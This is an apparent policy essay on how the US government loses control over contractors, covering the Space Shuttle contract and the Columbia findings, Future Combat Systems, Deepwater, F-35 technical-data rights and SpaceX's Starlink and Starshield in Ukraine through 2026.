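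The same safety panel reviewed the contract in November 1996 and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that the desire to cut costs was weakening the programme's ability to manage risk. In 2000 NASA accepted that it had cut too many staff and said it would hire several hundred people at its human spaceflight centres. By one estimate, the contract saved more than $1 billion in its first six years, but its supporters had expected it to save $500 million to $1 billion every year by the early 2000s.

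In 2001 the Shuttle's programme manager, Ron Dittemore, used the earlier transfer of work as a reason to propose transferring more. He thought NASA was unlikely ever to recover the responsibilities it had given away, and that splitting the work between the agency and the company was a poor arrangement. His plan would have moved 700 to 900 NASA employees, including astronauts, flight directors and safety staff, into a private organisation. NASA's main role in operations would then have been to audit safety.

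### What the Columbia investigators blamed

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing, which let in very hot air on re-entry.

United Space Alliance did not manage the tank contract. NASA had planned to transfer it, but the Marshall Space Flight Center and its contractors blocked the move. The foam therefore came from a part of the Shuttle that NASA still bought directly.

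NASA's own managers also made the most criticised decisions during the flight. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing to see how badly the foam had damaged it, but managers refused to request them. Foam had struck earlier Shuttles without causing a disaster, and over 22 years NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board found similar habits behind the loss of Challenger in 1986, ten years before the contract. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organisational cause of the Columbia accident was "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

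The board did hold the contract partly responsible for that loss. It called poor communication a foundation for the accident and traced some of it to the extra reviews and reporting lines the contract created. The clearest example is hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong and how serious it would be. United Space Alliance delegated this work to Boeing, which had bought Rockwell's half of the company. By 2001 the Shuttle programme no longer required Boeing to consider the vehicle as a whole, so Boeing examined each system separately, and nobody in the programme's management was responsible for combining the results. Such an arrangement can miss dangers like foam from the tank hitting the wing. NASA did have a hazard report on debris, but the board considered it useless for making decisions.

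The investigators also looked at the bolt catchers, which catch pieces of the bolts that hold the boosters to the tank. According to Spaceflight Now's list of the board's findings, quality checks on these critical parts could not show whether they met the contract's requirements. The bolt catchers did not cause the accident, but NASA had evidently lost the ability to judge them as well as the foam.

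The board recommended that an independent technical authority control safety requirements, free from a programme manager's concerns about cost and schedule. One of its models was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser whose engineers verify each launch for the Air Force. The board gave failure rates of 2.9 per cent for launches the corporation verified and 14.6 per cent for commercial launches, though other differences between the launches may explain part of that gap.

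### Why the Army hired Boeing

Future Combat Systems was to consist of 14 major systems, including crewed vehicles and robots, linked by a new information network. It would need about 63 million lines of software, more than three times as many as the F-35 fighter. The Army planned to develop everything in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes. In May 2003 it hired Boeing as lead systems integrator, with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) as Boeing's subcontractor in that role.

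The Army did not think it could manage Future Combat Systems itself. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), its infantry, armour, artillery and aviation branches had traditionally developed their own equipment, and the Army had struggled to make it work together afterwards. The Army had specialists in tanks but too few in software and networks. It also had too few people to run a separate office for each vehicle, because the Defense Department had cut its civilian workforce by 38 per cent between 1989 and 2002, and many of those cuts fell on the staff who buy weapons.

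The shortage was obvious in the joint teams that managed the work. On the network team, Boeing and SAIC had 28 people for every Army representative. The ratio was about 15 to one on the team for crewed vehicles, where the Army had more expertise. These figures understate the imbalance, because the Army counted staff from other service companies as its own.

The arrangement gave the Army some advantages. It could veto Boeing's choice of major subcontractors, and it took part in choosing smaller ones that a customer would normally leave to the prime contractor. It could also insist that different vehicles use the same engines and sensors. But the Army had no direct contracts with the vehicle makers, so its orders to them had to go through Boeing.

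### GAO's warnings about independence

The GAO was concerned that Army officials would find it hard to criticise decisions they had helped to make. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, had raised a similar concern in 2004 about the tension between the officials' roles as Boeing's teammates and as representatives of the customer.

For example, the Army originally required each crewed vehicle to weigh no more than 24 tons so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry it. At that weight, the vehicles could not carry enough armour to protect their crews. The Army and Boeing studied the problem together, and the Army raised the limit to 29 tons, which meant using the larger C-17. The change was reasonable, but Boeing had helped to relax a requirement it had to meet. GAO warned that more such changes could keep the programme going while the Army got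 less for its money.

Boeing also helped to judge and supply the product. It jointly led the organisation that tested prototypes, and some Army testers doubted that they could remain independent. The Army let Boeing develop the software that would connect all the vehicles, and another part of Boeing won the contract for the soldiers' display software. A new contract in 2006 barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for further subcontracts, but Boeing kept the work it already had.

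Boeing could earn a fee of up to $2.3 billion under the 2006 contract. Its potential fees over the whole development effort were roughly 30 per cent of the value of the work it was doing itself, because they also covered work by subcontractors. It could earn more than 80 per cent of the fee by the end of a design review planned for 2011, before the Army had fully tested the prototypes. GAO found that most cost growth on 26 earlier weapons programmes came after the equivalent review. Like most development contracts, this one paid for the company's best efforts and did not require the equipment to work.

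The Army restructured Future Combat Systems in 2004, and costs and delays rose sharply. The Army attributed the increases to its own changes to the plan and paid Boeing the full incentive fee at the next evaluation. The Pentagon also classed nearly all the cost growth as changes in scope, so it did not have to make the formal reassessment that the law requires when a programme's costs rise too far.

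The Pentagon replied that Boeing's role was typical of a prime contractor. GAO disagreed because Boeing was managing, on the government's behalf, what would normally have been several programmes. The Pentagon's head of acquisition, Kenneth Krieg, had called the contracting strategy "experimental", according to Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007). His department had also failed to hold a review it had planned for 18 months after the start. Congress eventually required a formal decision meeting, which the Pentagon scheduled for 2009.

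### How much the contract contributed to the failure

Future Combat Systems was the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned, according to a RAND study of its history (Gordon, 2012). The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 and moved some of its work to later projects.

Much of what went wrong with Future Combat Systems had little to do with hiring an integrator. The Pentagon broke its own policy by approving the programme in 2003, when all 49 of its critical technologies were immature. The Army had set the original weight limit and was developing the advanced armour outside Boeing's contract. An Army office managing ordinary contracts would have faced the same choice between protection and weight when that armour proved less effective than expected.

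The form of the contract probably made it harder to recognise failure and stop. Boeing could profit from continuing, Army officials shared responsibility for Boeing's decisions, and the contract paid most of the fee before the hardest tests. By 2006 the estimated cost of developing and buying the equipment had risen from $77 billion to at least $150 billion in 2003 dollars, although the higher figure came from independent estimators and the Army's own was lower. The government cancelled the programme before buying the equipment in quantity, so it did not spend most of that money. Development was still expensive, and by the end of the 2009 financial year the fee schedule had made almost $1.2 billion available to Boeing on top of its costs.

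### Deepwater's patrol boats

In June 2002, the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. One of the venture's first jobs was to lengthen patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet so that they could launch a new type of small boat. The Coast Guard planned to convert 49 boats but stopped at eight. It took all eight out of service after their hulls developed structural problems. This left it short of patrol boats, especially around Florida. The conversions had cost $87 million, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2009).

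The DHS Inspector General began looking into the boats after its hotline received a complaint in February 2006 about safety and security weaknesses, according to its report *110'/123' Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007). The reliance on a hotline complaint to prompt the review suggests that oversight was not working well.

The Coast Guard also let the contractor depart significantly from its standards for cutters, which are its larger vessels, and certify for itself that its designs complied. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2007) added that vague terms made it hard to hold the contractor to account, because the two sides could interpret important performance requirements differently.

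David Walker, the head of GAO, thought the Coast Guard and the Army had made nearly opposite mistakes. He told Congress that the Coast Guard had supervised its integrator too little and had not made it hold proper competitions among suppliers. The Army had worked so closely with Boeing that it risked losing its independence, according to Government Executive's *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (2007).

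### Taking the work back

The Coast Guard announced on 17 April 2007 that it would become its own lead systems integrator (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Congress was considering several bills to restructure Deepwater, and one measure included $30 million for four new patrol boats to help fill the gap.

Congress also restricted the use of integrators more widely. The defence authorisation act for 2007 generally barred them from having a direct financial interest in the parts of the systems they managed, a rule much like the Air Force's for Ramo-Wooldridge. From October 2010, the act for 2008 stopped the Pentagon from giving new companies the role on major systems. In 2010 Congress told the Coast Guard to stop using private integrators, with some exceptions.

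The Coast Guard took much longer to rebuild its capacity than to announce the change. Its first major purchase under direct management was the Fast Response Cutter, a new patrol boat, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Coast Guard's Acquisition of the Sentinel Class* (2012). The first one entered service in 2012, five years after the announcement. That is only a rough guide to how long the rebuilding took, because even a fully staffed agency would have needed several years to buy a new boat.

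The Coast Guard still had difficulties with ship design after it took back direct management. Nearly two decades later, GAO advised it to settle the design of its Offshore Patrol Cutter before authorising more ships in a new batch. The Department of Homeland Security replied that its existing procedures were sufficient.

### The three programmes by the six tests

| Test | Space Shuttle, 1996 to 2003 | Future Combat Systems, 2003 to 2009 | Deepwater, 2002 to 2007 |
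|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong in law. NASA decided whether to launch. | Shared in practice. Boeing helped to refine the requirements. | Weakened by vague contract terms. |
| Information | Less direct after NASA cut inspections. | Plentiful, but much of it came through Boeing. | Poor. The contractor certified its own designs. |
| Competence | Falling, as experienced engineers left oversight work. | Weak in software and networks. | The Coast Guard had its own design standards but did not enforce them. |
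| Custody | NASA owned the Shuttles. | The Pentagon cancelled the programme before most of the equipment existed. | The Coast Guard owned the boats. |
| Replaceability | Poor. The company had about 10,000 employees. | Poor. Boeing's software was meant to connect everything. | Moderate. The Coast Guard took over the role but needed years to rebuild. |
| Usable sanctions | NASA could withhold fees. | The Army rarely blamed Boeing, so it had little reason to withhold fees. | Hard to use when the two sides could dispute what the contract required. |

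### The case for hiring an integrator

Officials who defend these contracts can fairly say that the government had already lost much of the expertise. In 2003 the Army could not have quickly hired the hundreds of software and network engineers it needed to manage the programme itself, because government hiring is slow. Boeing already employed such people. Schriever had brought Ramo-Wooldridge into the Air Force's missile programme for much the same reason, and the programme delivered its missiles.

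This defence is stronger for the Army than for NASA. The Army had never had enough people with the necessary skills, whereas NASA had thousands of experienced Shuttle staff in 1993 and chose to cut their number. Even so, Goldin had a shrinking Shuttle budget. Keeping two teams to check every launch would have taken money from something else, such as the International Space Station, which the White House wanted NASA to finish.

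GAO treated a proposal to use an integrator as a warning that the government might be pursuing "a solution that it does not have the capacity to manage", though it did not consider the practice wrong in principle. It asked whether the Pentagon should run smaller programmes, strengthen its own workforce, or do both. The Army could have started with a few vehicles that its own engineers understood, but only by giving up its plan to develop a whole new force at once.

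## The F-35 and the large defence contractors

Most large American weapons come from companies that have private shareholders and sell mainly to the US government. The Pentagon decides what a fighter or submarine should do, and one of a few contractors builds it. The F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin makes for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries, is the most expensive product of this arrangement. The US military has more than 800 F-35s, but its mechanics often cannot repair one without help from the companies that made it.

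### Galbraith's case for nationalisation

In 1969 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote a New York Times article called "The Big Defense Firms Are Really Public Firms and Should be Nationalized". According to Acquisition Talk's *Are defense firms really public firms?* (2018), he thought weapons makers who claimed to be private corporations were making a mockery of free enterprise. Under his plan, as described in Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, the government would buy out a company's shareholders with US bonds once the company depended on government business beyond a certain level. Time saw some logic in this, because a state-owned company could keep skilled teams together when orders were short, but it thought few Americans liked the idea of takeovers.

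Galbraith also believed that shareholders in large corporations were too scattered to control the managers. If so, buying out the shareholders would change little about how the companies worked. Digitopoly (2017) replies that investors later organised themselves. Large funds came to dominate the stock market, and private equity firms bought shares and intervened in management. Managers who waste money now have more to fear from their companies' owners than Galbraith expected.

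A private company can also disagree with its customer. After the military cancelled the project that led to the Atlas missile, Convair kept paying for the work, which a state arsenal could not easily have done.

Both advantages are weaker in defence than elsewhere. Shareholders want profit, but a sole supplier can raise it by charging more as well as by spending less. A company can also lose much of its independence without a change of owner. According to Acquisition Talk's *The defense industry and the road to nationalization* (2022), a professor named Judson warned at a 1975 congressional hearing that the government's many controls on its suppliers could turn them into a "quasi-nationalized segment of our economy", which he called a terrible price to pay.

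Nationalisation came up again after a Trump administration official suggested that the government take part-ownership of companies like Lockheed Martin. The Stimson Center's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* argues that some public ownership could reduce the industry's lobbying of Congress. It might, though members of Congress also protect government depots and shipyards in their districts.

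### One buyer and one seller

Economists call a market with a single buyer and a single seller a bilateral monopoly. The seller won't accept less than its costs and the buyer won't pay more than the product is worth to it, but they could settle on any price in between. The price depends largely on what each would do if the talks failed. An air force with no other way to get a new fighter is in a weak position, and so is a company that would have to close its only factory without the sale.

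The government can pressure a contractor in several ways, but most become harder to use when it badly needs the product.

| Lever | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Decide what the product must do. | Later changes need a new negotiation. |
| Cost audits | Check the company's costs when there is no rival bid. | An audit shows what the work cost, which may be more than it should have cost. |
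| Export licences | Block sales to other countries. | Fewer foreign buyers can mean a higher price for each US aircraft. |
| Security clearances | Bar a company or its staff from secret work. | Barring a sole supplier also stops the government's project. |
| Progress payments | Pay as the work proceeds, and hold money back if it goes badly. | A company short of cash may deliver even later. |

Progress payments also support Galbraith's description, because they mean that the customer supplies much of the money a contractor needs to operate.

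The companies have their own sources of power. A sole supplier knows that the government cannot buy from anyone else. A large programme has suppliers in many congressional districts, so cancelling it would eliminate jobs in all of them. The company's engineers know the design better than anyone else, so officials who want to change one part often have to ask the manufacturer what else the change would affect and how much it would cost.

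### From 51 prime contractors to five

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) says that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell during the 1990s from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

| Product | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
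| Surface ships | 8 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 1 |

Companies merged mainly when defence budgets fell. New programmes had also become rare, and a company that lost one competition could not always afford to keep its designers until the next. The government therefore helped create the shortage of suppliers by ordering fewer kinds of weapons.

The effect of consolidation on prices is less clear. The department acknowledged that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices. It was more worried about supply shortages and weaker incentives to innovate or perform well. The Heritage Foundation's *The State of Competition in the Defense Industry* (2022) warns against artificially creating competition where it doesn't arise by itself, since the aim is good equipment at a reasonable price. Paying two companies to make the same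 fighter would be expensive.

The department awards 50 to 60 per cent of its contract money through competition. For major weapons and equipment, including their maintenance, the share is 15 to 40 per cent. Companies compete hard for the contract to build a new aircraft, but the winner may then have decades of work with no rival.

### What the government did not buy with the F-35

Lockheed Martin beat Boeing to the F-35 contract in 2001. At the time, the Pentagon favoured an approach called Total System Performance, under which the winning company would look after a weapon for its whole life. This approach reflected the same confidence in industry that led the Army and Coast Guard to hire lead systems integrators soon afterwards.

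Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, called this a "serious mistake" in May 2023. He said it created "a perpetual monopoly" and that he had spent years struggling to overcome "acquisition malpractice", according to a transcript of his remarks, Defense Writers Group's *Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2023). He had earlier used "acquisition malpractice" to describe a different F-35 decision, to start production years before the first test flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Concurrency Was Acquisition Malpractice*.

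Under US rules, the government's rights to technical data depend mainly on who paid to develop the technology. The government can usually share the data with a company's competitors if it paid for the development, but not if the company did. Whoever paid, the government can demand full rights to the data needed for operation and maintenance, but this excludes detailed manufacturing data. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that its own staff and contractors often misunderstand the exception.

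The government also has to obtain the data it has rights to. In 2022 the general in charge of the F-35 asked for $500 million to get the data that the services needed to manage their own spare parts. He told Congress, "We have the rights to that data" (Insinna, 2022, *Pentagon wants $500M to get data to manage F-35 parts*), but the government would still have to pay for its delivery.

A Lockheed spokesperson told NTD that the company supplies all the data its contracts require and that the government has unlimited access to operation and maintenance data (*F-35 Stealth Fighter Only Mission Capable About Half the Time*). Even if this is true, mechanics may still lack the information they need, because the contracts may have required too little data and the manuals may not be detailed enough.

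### What the missing data meant for repairs and software

GAO's *F-35 Aircraft*, published in 2023, reports that mechanics could not open the Lockheed-owned database containing the part numbers they needed to order spares. Of 14 bases that answered a survey question on this, seven had to ask a contractor for the number about half the time or more, and another three always had to ask. One deployed unit had to bring a contractor to its ship by helicopter to fix an ejection seat.

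Depots, the large government workshops that repair components, had similar trouble. Their manuals rarely had enough detail for workers to repair a part. Lockheed planned and managed the work, while the depots supplied the buildings and labour and acted much like its subcontractors. When the depots could do a repair, they took 72 days on average, less than half as long as the manufacturers. But the military still sent 73 per cent of components back to the manufacturers.

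Lockheed could not have solved this alone, because more than 30 other manufacturers were involved in setting up the depots' repair work and some guarded their data. One was reluctant to share its data, partly because it feared that Lockheed would get hold of it. Kendall said in his 2023 remarks that subcontractors were as keen as Lockheed to protect their business.

The aircraft's software has more than 8 million lines of code, all written by Lockheed and its subcontractors. The services maintain the software on other aircraft and wanted to do the same for the F-35, but GAO found that the programme had not acquired the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. The government and Lockheed also litigated for nearly five years over software called "F-35 In a Box". They settled out of court in March 2024, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon office that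 manages the aircraft.

Missing data can also limit competition. Suppose the government paid for most of a radar, but the manufacturer developed one component at its own expense. The government can give other companies the data for everything except that component. Pentagon officials call rights with such gaps "Swiss cheese" data rights. Few companies could bid to maintain the radar from incomplete drawings, so the manufacturer's small investment can protect its position on a system that taxpayers mostly funded.

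### How a missing right becomes expensive

The price of data rises after the contract is signed because the government loses its alternatives one at a time:

1. While companies are competing, the government can give credit to a bidder that offers better data rights. The law stops it from demanding more than the standard rights as a condition of the contract, but a bidder may offer them to win.
2. The government signs without the extra rights. This saves money at first, and the officials may not know which data they will need in 20 years.
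3. The losing company breaks up its design team or moves it to other work.
4. The government buys hundreds of aircraft, trains pilots and mechanics to use them and retires older models. It can no longer switch to another aircraft at a reasonable cost.
5. The government asks for the data. The manufacturer is now the only seller, and the sale would reduce its income from repairs. Each subcontractor with its own data can bargain separately.
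6. Staff have to assemble and check the data, and the depots need equipment and training before they can use it.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft flies for 30 years, and leaving repairs to the manufacturer costs the government an extra $100 million a year, of which $40 million is the manufacturer's profit and $60 million is waste from shipping and delay. A bidder that hands over the data at the start gives up $1.2 billion in future profit (ignoring interest and inflation), and it cannot charge much more than that while a rival is offering similar data.

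Ten years later, the manufacturer has only $0.8 billion of repair profit left to lose, but the data would still save the government $2 billion. Without a rival, the price could be anywhere between those figures. If the two sides settle on the midpoint, the government pays $1.4 billion for 20 years of benefit, when it could have had 30 years for $1.2 billion. By then it has also paid $1 billion in extra repair costs.

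In theory, the government gets some of this back because companies that expect profitable repairs will bid less for the original contract. But it does not recover the $600 million wasted in the first ten years. The F-35's development contract also reimbursed Lockheed's costs, so a low bid would not have guaranteed a low final price.

Military Times' *Navy cannibalizing materiel for spare parts, watchdog says* (2025) notes that asking for too much data can greatly increase costs or put companies off bidding, so buying every possible right at the start is not a good solution either. To choose and obtain the right data, the government needs engineers who can predict which data will matter, as well as bargaining power.

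### Readiness and cost up to 2026

The F-35 became less available as the fleet grew. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that US aircraft could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in the 2021 financial year to 44 per cent in 2025, and the share of time that they could fly all of them fell from 38 per cent to 25 per cent. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that operating and maintaining the US fleet until 2088 would cost $1.6 trillion.

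Missing data explains only part of the poor record. The programme office mainly blames the services for buying aircraft before they had paid for enough spare parts and repair capacity. In 2025 the military also accepted new aircraft that could not yet fly missions because their software was late. A 2022 Pentagon analysis projected that about 75 per cent of the Air Force's F-35s would be available if the repair depots reached their planned capacity, and about 60 per cent if they did not. But a lack of money, as well as missing data, had delayed the depots.

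The programme office started a recovery plan in 2025 and estimates that the plan needs $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. The office hopes to raise the two readiness figures to 80 and 65 per cent by 2030. More spare parts should help, but GAO found that the plan does not solve the long-standing problem of access to technical data. In 2014, GAO had recommended a long-term plan for the F-35's intellectual property, and the Pentagon had still not fully carried it out.

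The office also tried to improve readiness by paying Lockheed bonuses. Between 2020 and 2023, it paid the company $114 million for aircraft readiness and the supply of parts, although both stagnated or got worse. Under the contract, the two sides could adjust the results for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance the services had postponed. The adjustments appeared to follow the contract, but without them the bonuses would have been about $60 million. The targets for full readiness were also well below what the services required. Officials explained that Lockheed had "a lot of leverage" in negotiations and would not have considered the services' requirements possible to meet.

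### Attempts to secure the data

Kendall promised a different approach for the Air Force's next fighter, then called Next Generation Air Dominance. The government would own the intellectual property it needed. Its engineers would work with each competing company in a shared digital design system, so they would know the designs in detail before the government chose a winner. The aircraft would have modular parts with published interfaces, so a new supplier could replace one part without the proprietary data for the rest. The Air Force planned to buy similar rights for its new drones and the B-21 bomber, according to Inside Defense's *Lessons learned from F-35*.

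The Air Force chose Boeing to build the fighter, now called the F-47, in March 2025. It will be years before anyone knows whether mechanics have the data they need. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that weapons programmes do not always plan properly for the data rights they will need.

In 2025 both the House and the Senate put "right-to-repair" provisions in their versions of the annual defence bill. The provisions would have required contractors to give the military better access to repair information, but industry groups opposed them, and negotiators left them out of the final law that December. GAO had also asked Congress to clarify how the Pentagon and contractors should treat manufacturing data, according to Military Times. A right-to-repair law would give the government more bargaining power on future contracts, but the government might still have to pay for data on aircraft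 it already owns.

### The 2026 limits on buybacks and executive pay

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed an order aimed at contractors' finances. It requires the Secretary of War to identify underperforming contractors, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026). A contractor can be deemed underperforming if it invests too little of its own money in production, gives government orders too low a priority or produces too slowly. The order is meant to stop such a company from paying dividends or buying back its own shares until it has fixed the problem. Future contracts must also link executives' pay to performance.

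The law firm Pillsbury points out that the Secretary has wide discretion over which companies to name. Another firm, Reed Smith, notes that the order does not define its key terms or how to measure performance, and that it may discourage some companies from taking defence contracts.

The order could give the government a more usable sanction, because stopping Lockheed's dividends would not ground any aircraft, while cancelling the F-35 would hurt the Air Force. Shareholders might press the company to solve its problems sooner. The company could also spend the unpaid dividends on new machinery, though it might simply keep the money. But a company with no rivals could ask for a higher price before accepting the new terms.

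More investment might ease some of the F-35's shortages. In 2025 Lockheed found that its suppliers could not make enough of 48 parts. But many shortages start at smaller companies, and limiting Lockheed's dividends would not necessarily persuade them to expand.

Control over a company's finances does not give mechanics its part numbers or programmers its source code. The Secretary might try threatening a dividend ban to obtain them, but the order's stated grounds concern investment, priorities and speed, and a company that had met its contract would have good reason to object. He would also need reliable evidence about who was to blame for delays. GAO received three different versions of the same spreadsheet when it asked how the programme office had calculated Lockheed's bonuses.

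### The F-35 by the six tests

| Test | The F-35 by 2026 | What the January 2026 order could add |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong over how many aircraft to buy, but weaker over maintenance. | Some power over dividends and pay, but none over the design. |
| Information | Poor on spare parts and on the details of many components. | No direct change. |
| Competence | Military depots work quickly when they have the data. | No change. |
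| Custody | The services hold the aircraft. Contractors hold the source code and many of the spares. | No change. |
| Replaceability | Very poor. The services depend on the aircraft and its makers. | No change, and it could put off new suppliers. |
| Usable sanctions | Weak. The government rewarded results below its own requirements. | A penalty that does not ground the aircraft. |

Galbraith's plan would go further than the order. If the government bought Lockheed, it would own the company's parts database and share of the source code, and could order the company's managers to release both. The other manufacturers would still own their data.

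The government would also have to keep better track of what it owned. It already owns the F-35's spare parts until someone fits them to an aircraft, but it has no complete record of how many it has bought or where they are. In 2023 GAO found that one prime contractor had lost more than a million of these parts, worth over $85 million, since May 2018. The programme office had reviewed less than 2 per cent of the losses.

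## SpaceX: when the government depends on a company one person controls

The American military has its F-35s, even if it lacks some of the data for them, but the government often buys only a service from SpaceX. The company, which Elon Musk founded in 2002 and controls, launches most American satellites on its Falcon 9 rocket and carries NASA's astronauts in its Dragon capsule. It also runs Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access. SpaceX owns and operates the rockets, capsules and Starlink satellites.

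### A contractor with other customers

The government reimbursed Lockheed Martin's costs while it developed the F-35. SpaceX usually agrees to a fixed price for a launch, a flight to the space station or a period of satellite service, and bears the loss if the work costs more than expected. SpaceX also pays for much of its own development, so it decides what to build next.

SpaceX once needed government work to survive. In 2008, after several failed launches, the company had almost no money left when NASA gave it a large contract, according to Brumfiel in *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust*. In the first nine months of 2026, launches brought in about $2.1 billion, Starlink $12.8 billion and artificial intelligence $10.9 billion. The US government provides about a fifth of the company's revenue, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*.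 By contrast, the North American Aviation division that built the Apollo spacecraft depended almost entirely on NASA.

The AI business comes from xAI, Musk's AI and social media company, which SpaceX bought early in 2026. xAI signed the White House accord on AI that September. Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* puts the combined company's capital spending in 2025 at $20.7 billion, more than half of it on AI. The company ended the year with $24.8 billion in cash. A company with that much money does not need the progress payments that keep a traditional contractor running.

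SpaceX was due to start trading publicly on 12 June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Elon Musk's SpaceX is about to make its debut on Wall Street* (2026). Its plan gave public investors one vote per share and insiders ten, which would leave Musk with 85 per cent of the votes. He is also chief executive and chairman. An ordinary defence company's board might dismiss a chief executive who quarrelled with its biggest customer, but SpaceX's directors could hardly dismiss Musk. He could outvote the government even if it bought a large block of the public shares.

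### Why a service gives the government less custody

NASA took delivery of the Apollo spacecraft and launched them itself. When NASA buys a Dragon flight, SpaceX keeps the capsule and the staff who know how to operate it. This matters less for a satellite launch, because the government no longer needs the rocket once its satellite is in orbit.

A communications service is different because the customer depends on the supplier for as long as it uses the service. An army may own its Starlink terminals, the dishes that connect to the satellites, but they work only while SpaceX lets them connect to its network. The company can remotely change where a terminal works or how fast the terminal can move before losing its connection. SpaceX also has residual control rights over the network, so if fighting moves into an area the contract does not mention, the company decides whether to provide coverage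 there, unless a law or government order settles the question.

### Starlink in Ukraine in 2022

SpaceX began supplying Starlink to Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It donated many of the terminals, and the American, Polish and German governments paid for others. The Pentagon announced its own contract for the service only in June 2023, so during the fighting of 2022 it had no contract under which it could tell SpaceX where Ukraine's terminals should work.

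The first dispute concerned Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. In a 2023 biography, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that American sanctions had barred him from providing service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. If so, the government could have overruled him, but only by acting while the attack was under way.

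The second case is more serious because it involves coverage Ukrainian troops were already using. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during the offensive to retake Kherson. *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) summarises the investigation, which relied on three people familiar with the order. At least a hundred terminals stopped working. Units lost contact with one another, drones stopped sending video and artillery could not aim properly. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for the failure to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, although Ukraine later took the town.

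Musk had denied such claims before, writing in March 2024, "We would never do such a thing." Zadorozhnyy, in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, adds that SpaceX did not publicly confirm the incident. The evidence for the order comes from anonymous sources, though three of them agreed. The effect on the battle is harder to establish, since an army can fail to surround an enemy for many reasons.

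According to Reuters' sources, Musk feared that a rapid Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. A former White House official said some American officials shared this fear, so the government might have made the same choice. But when Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the outage, their counterparts had few answers, according to Mint's *When Elon Musk shutdown Starlink in 2022, drones went dark*.

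### What Starshield changed

SpaceX introduced Starshield, a version of its satellite technology for governments, in December 2022. Ukraine received 500 Starshield terminals in a trial in 2024, and by the end of that year two Pentagon contracts provided 3,000, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Starshield access is still crippled* (2026). Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) that Starshield was partly meant to give the military more reliable communications under government control.

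The name Starshield covers two different arrangements. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including a network for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. But Ukraine's terminals connect through the ordinary Starlink satellites, which SpaceX owns. For those terminals, the government has bought a service with stronger encryption and contractual promises. It may have a legal claim if SpaceX breaks those promises, but the company's engineers still operate the network.

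### The quarrel of June 2025

Musk was a close adviser to President Trump until May 2025. On 5 June, during a public argument over a spending bill, Trump suggested that the easiest way to save money was to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon immediately. That evening a stranger on his social network, X, advised him to cool off, and he withdrew the threat.

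The administration then reviewed SpaceX's contracts to see which it could cancel. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had judged most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to end.

Neither man's threat was very convincing, because carrying it out would have hurt his own side too. Without Dragon, NASA would have had no American spacecraft to take its crews to the space station. SpaceX would have lost a large customer in the government, and retiring Dragon would have damaged its reputation with other customers. The Pentagon depends in a similar way on sole suppliers of traditional weapons, but most of those suppliers would not survive long without its business.

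NASA also had more to lose than SpaceX. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX $946 million for three more crew flights. That is less than 4 per cent of what SpaceX's three main businesses earned in the first nine months of the year. If NASA cancelled the flights, SpaceX would lose little of its revenue, but NASA would lose its only American way of getting astronauts to the station.

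The government continued to rely on SpaceX despite the quarrel. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a left-leaning group, counted at least $10 billion in new contracts for the company between May 2025 and November 2026. These included nearly $2.3 billion for a military communications network and nearly $4.2 billion for a system to track targets from space.

### Who slowed Starshield in October 2026?

On 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when they moved quickly. Two days later, an official in Kyiv said they worked only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour, which made it harder for Ukrainian drones to intercept fast Russian ones. Musk wrote on X that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits.

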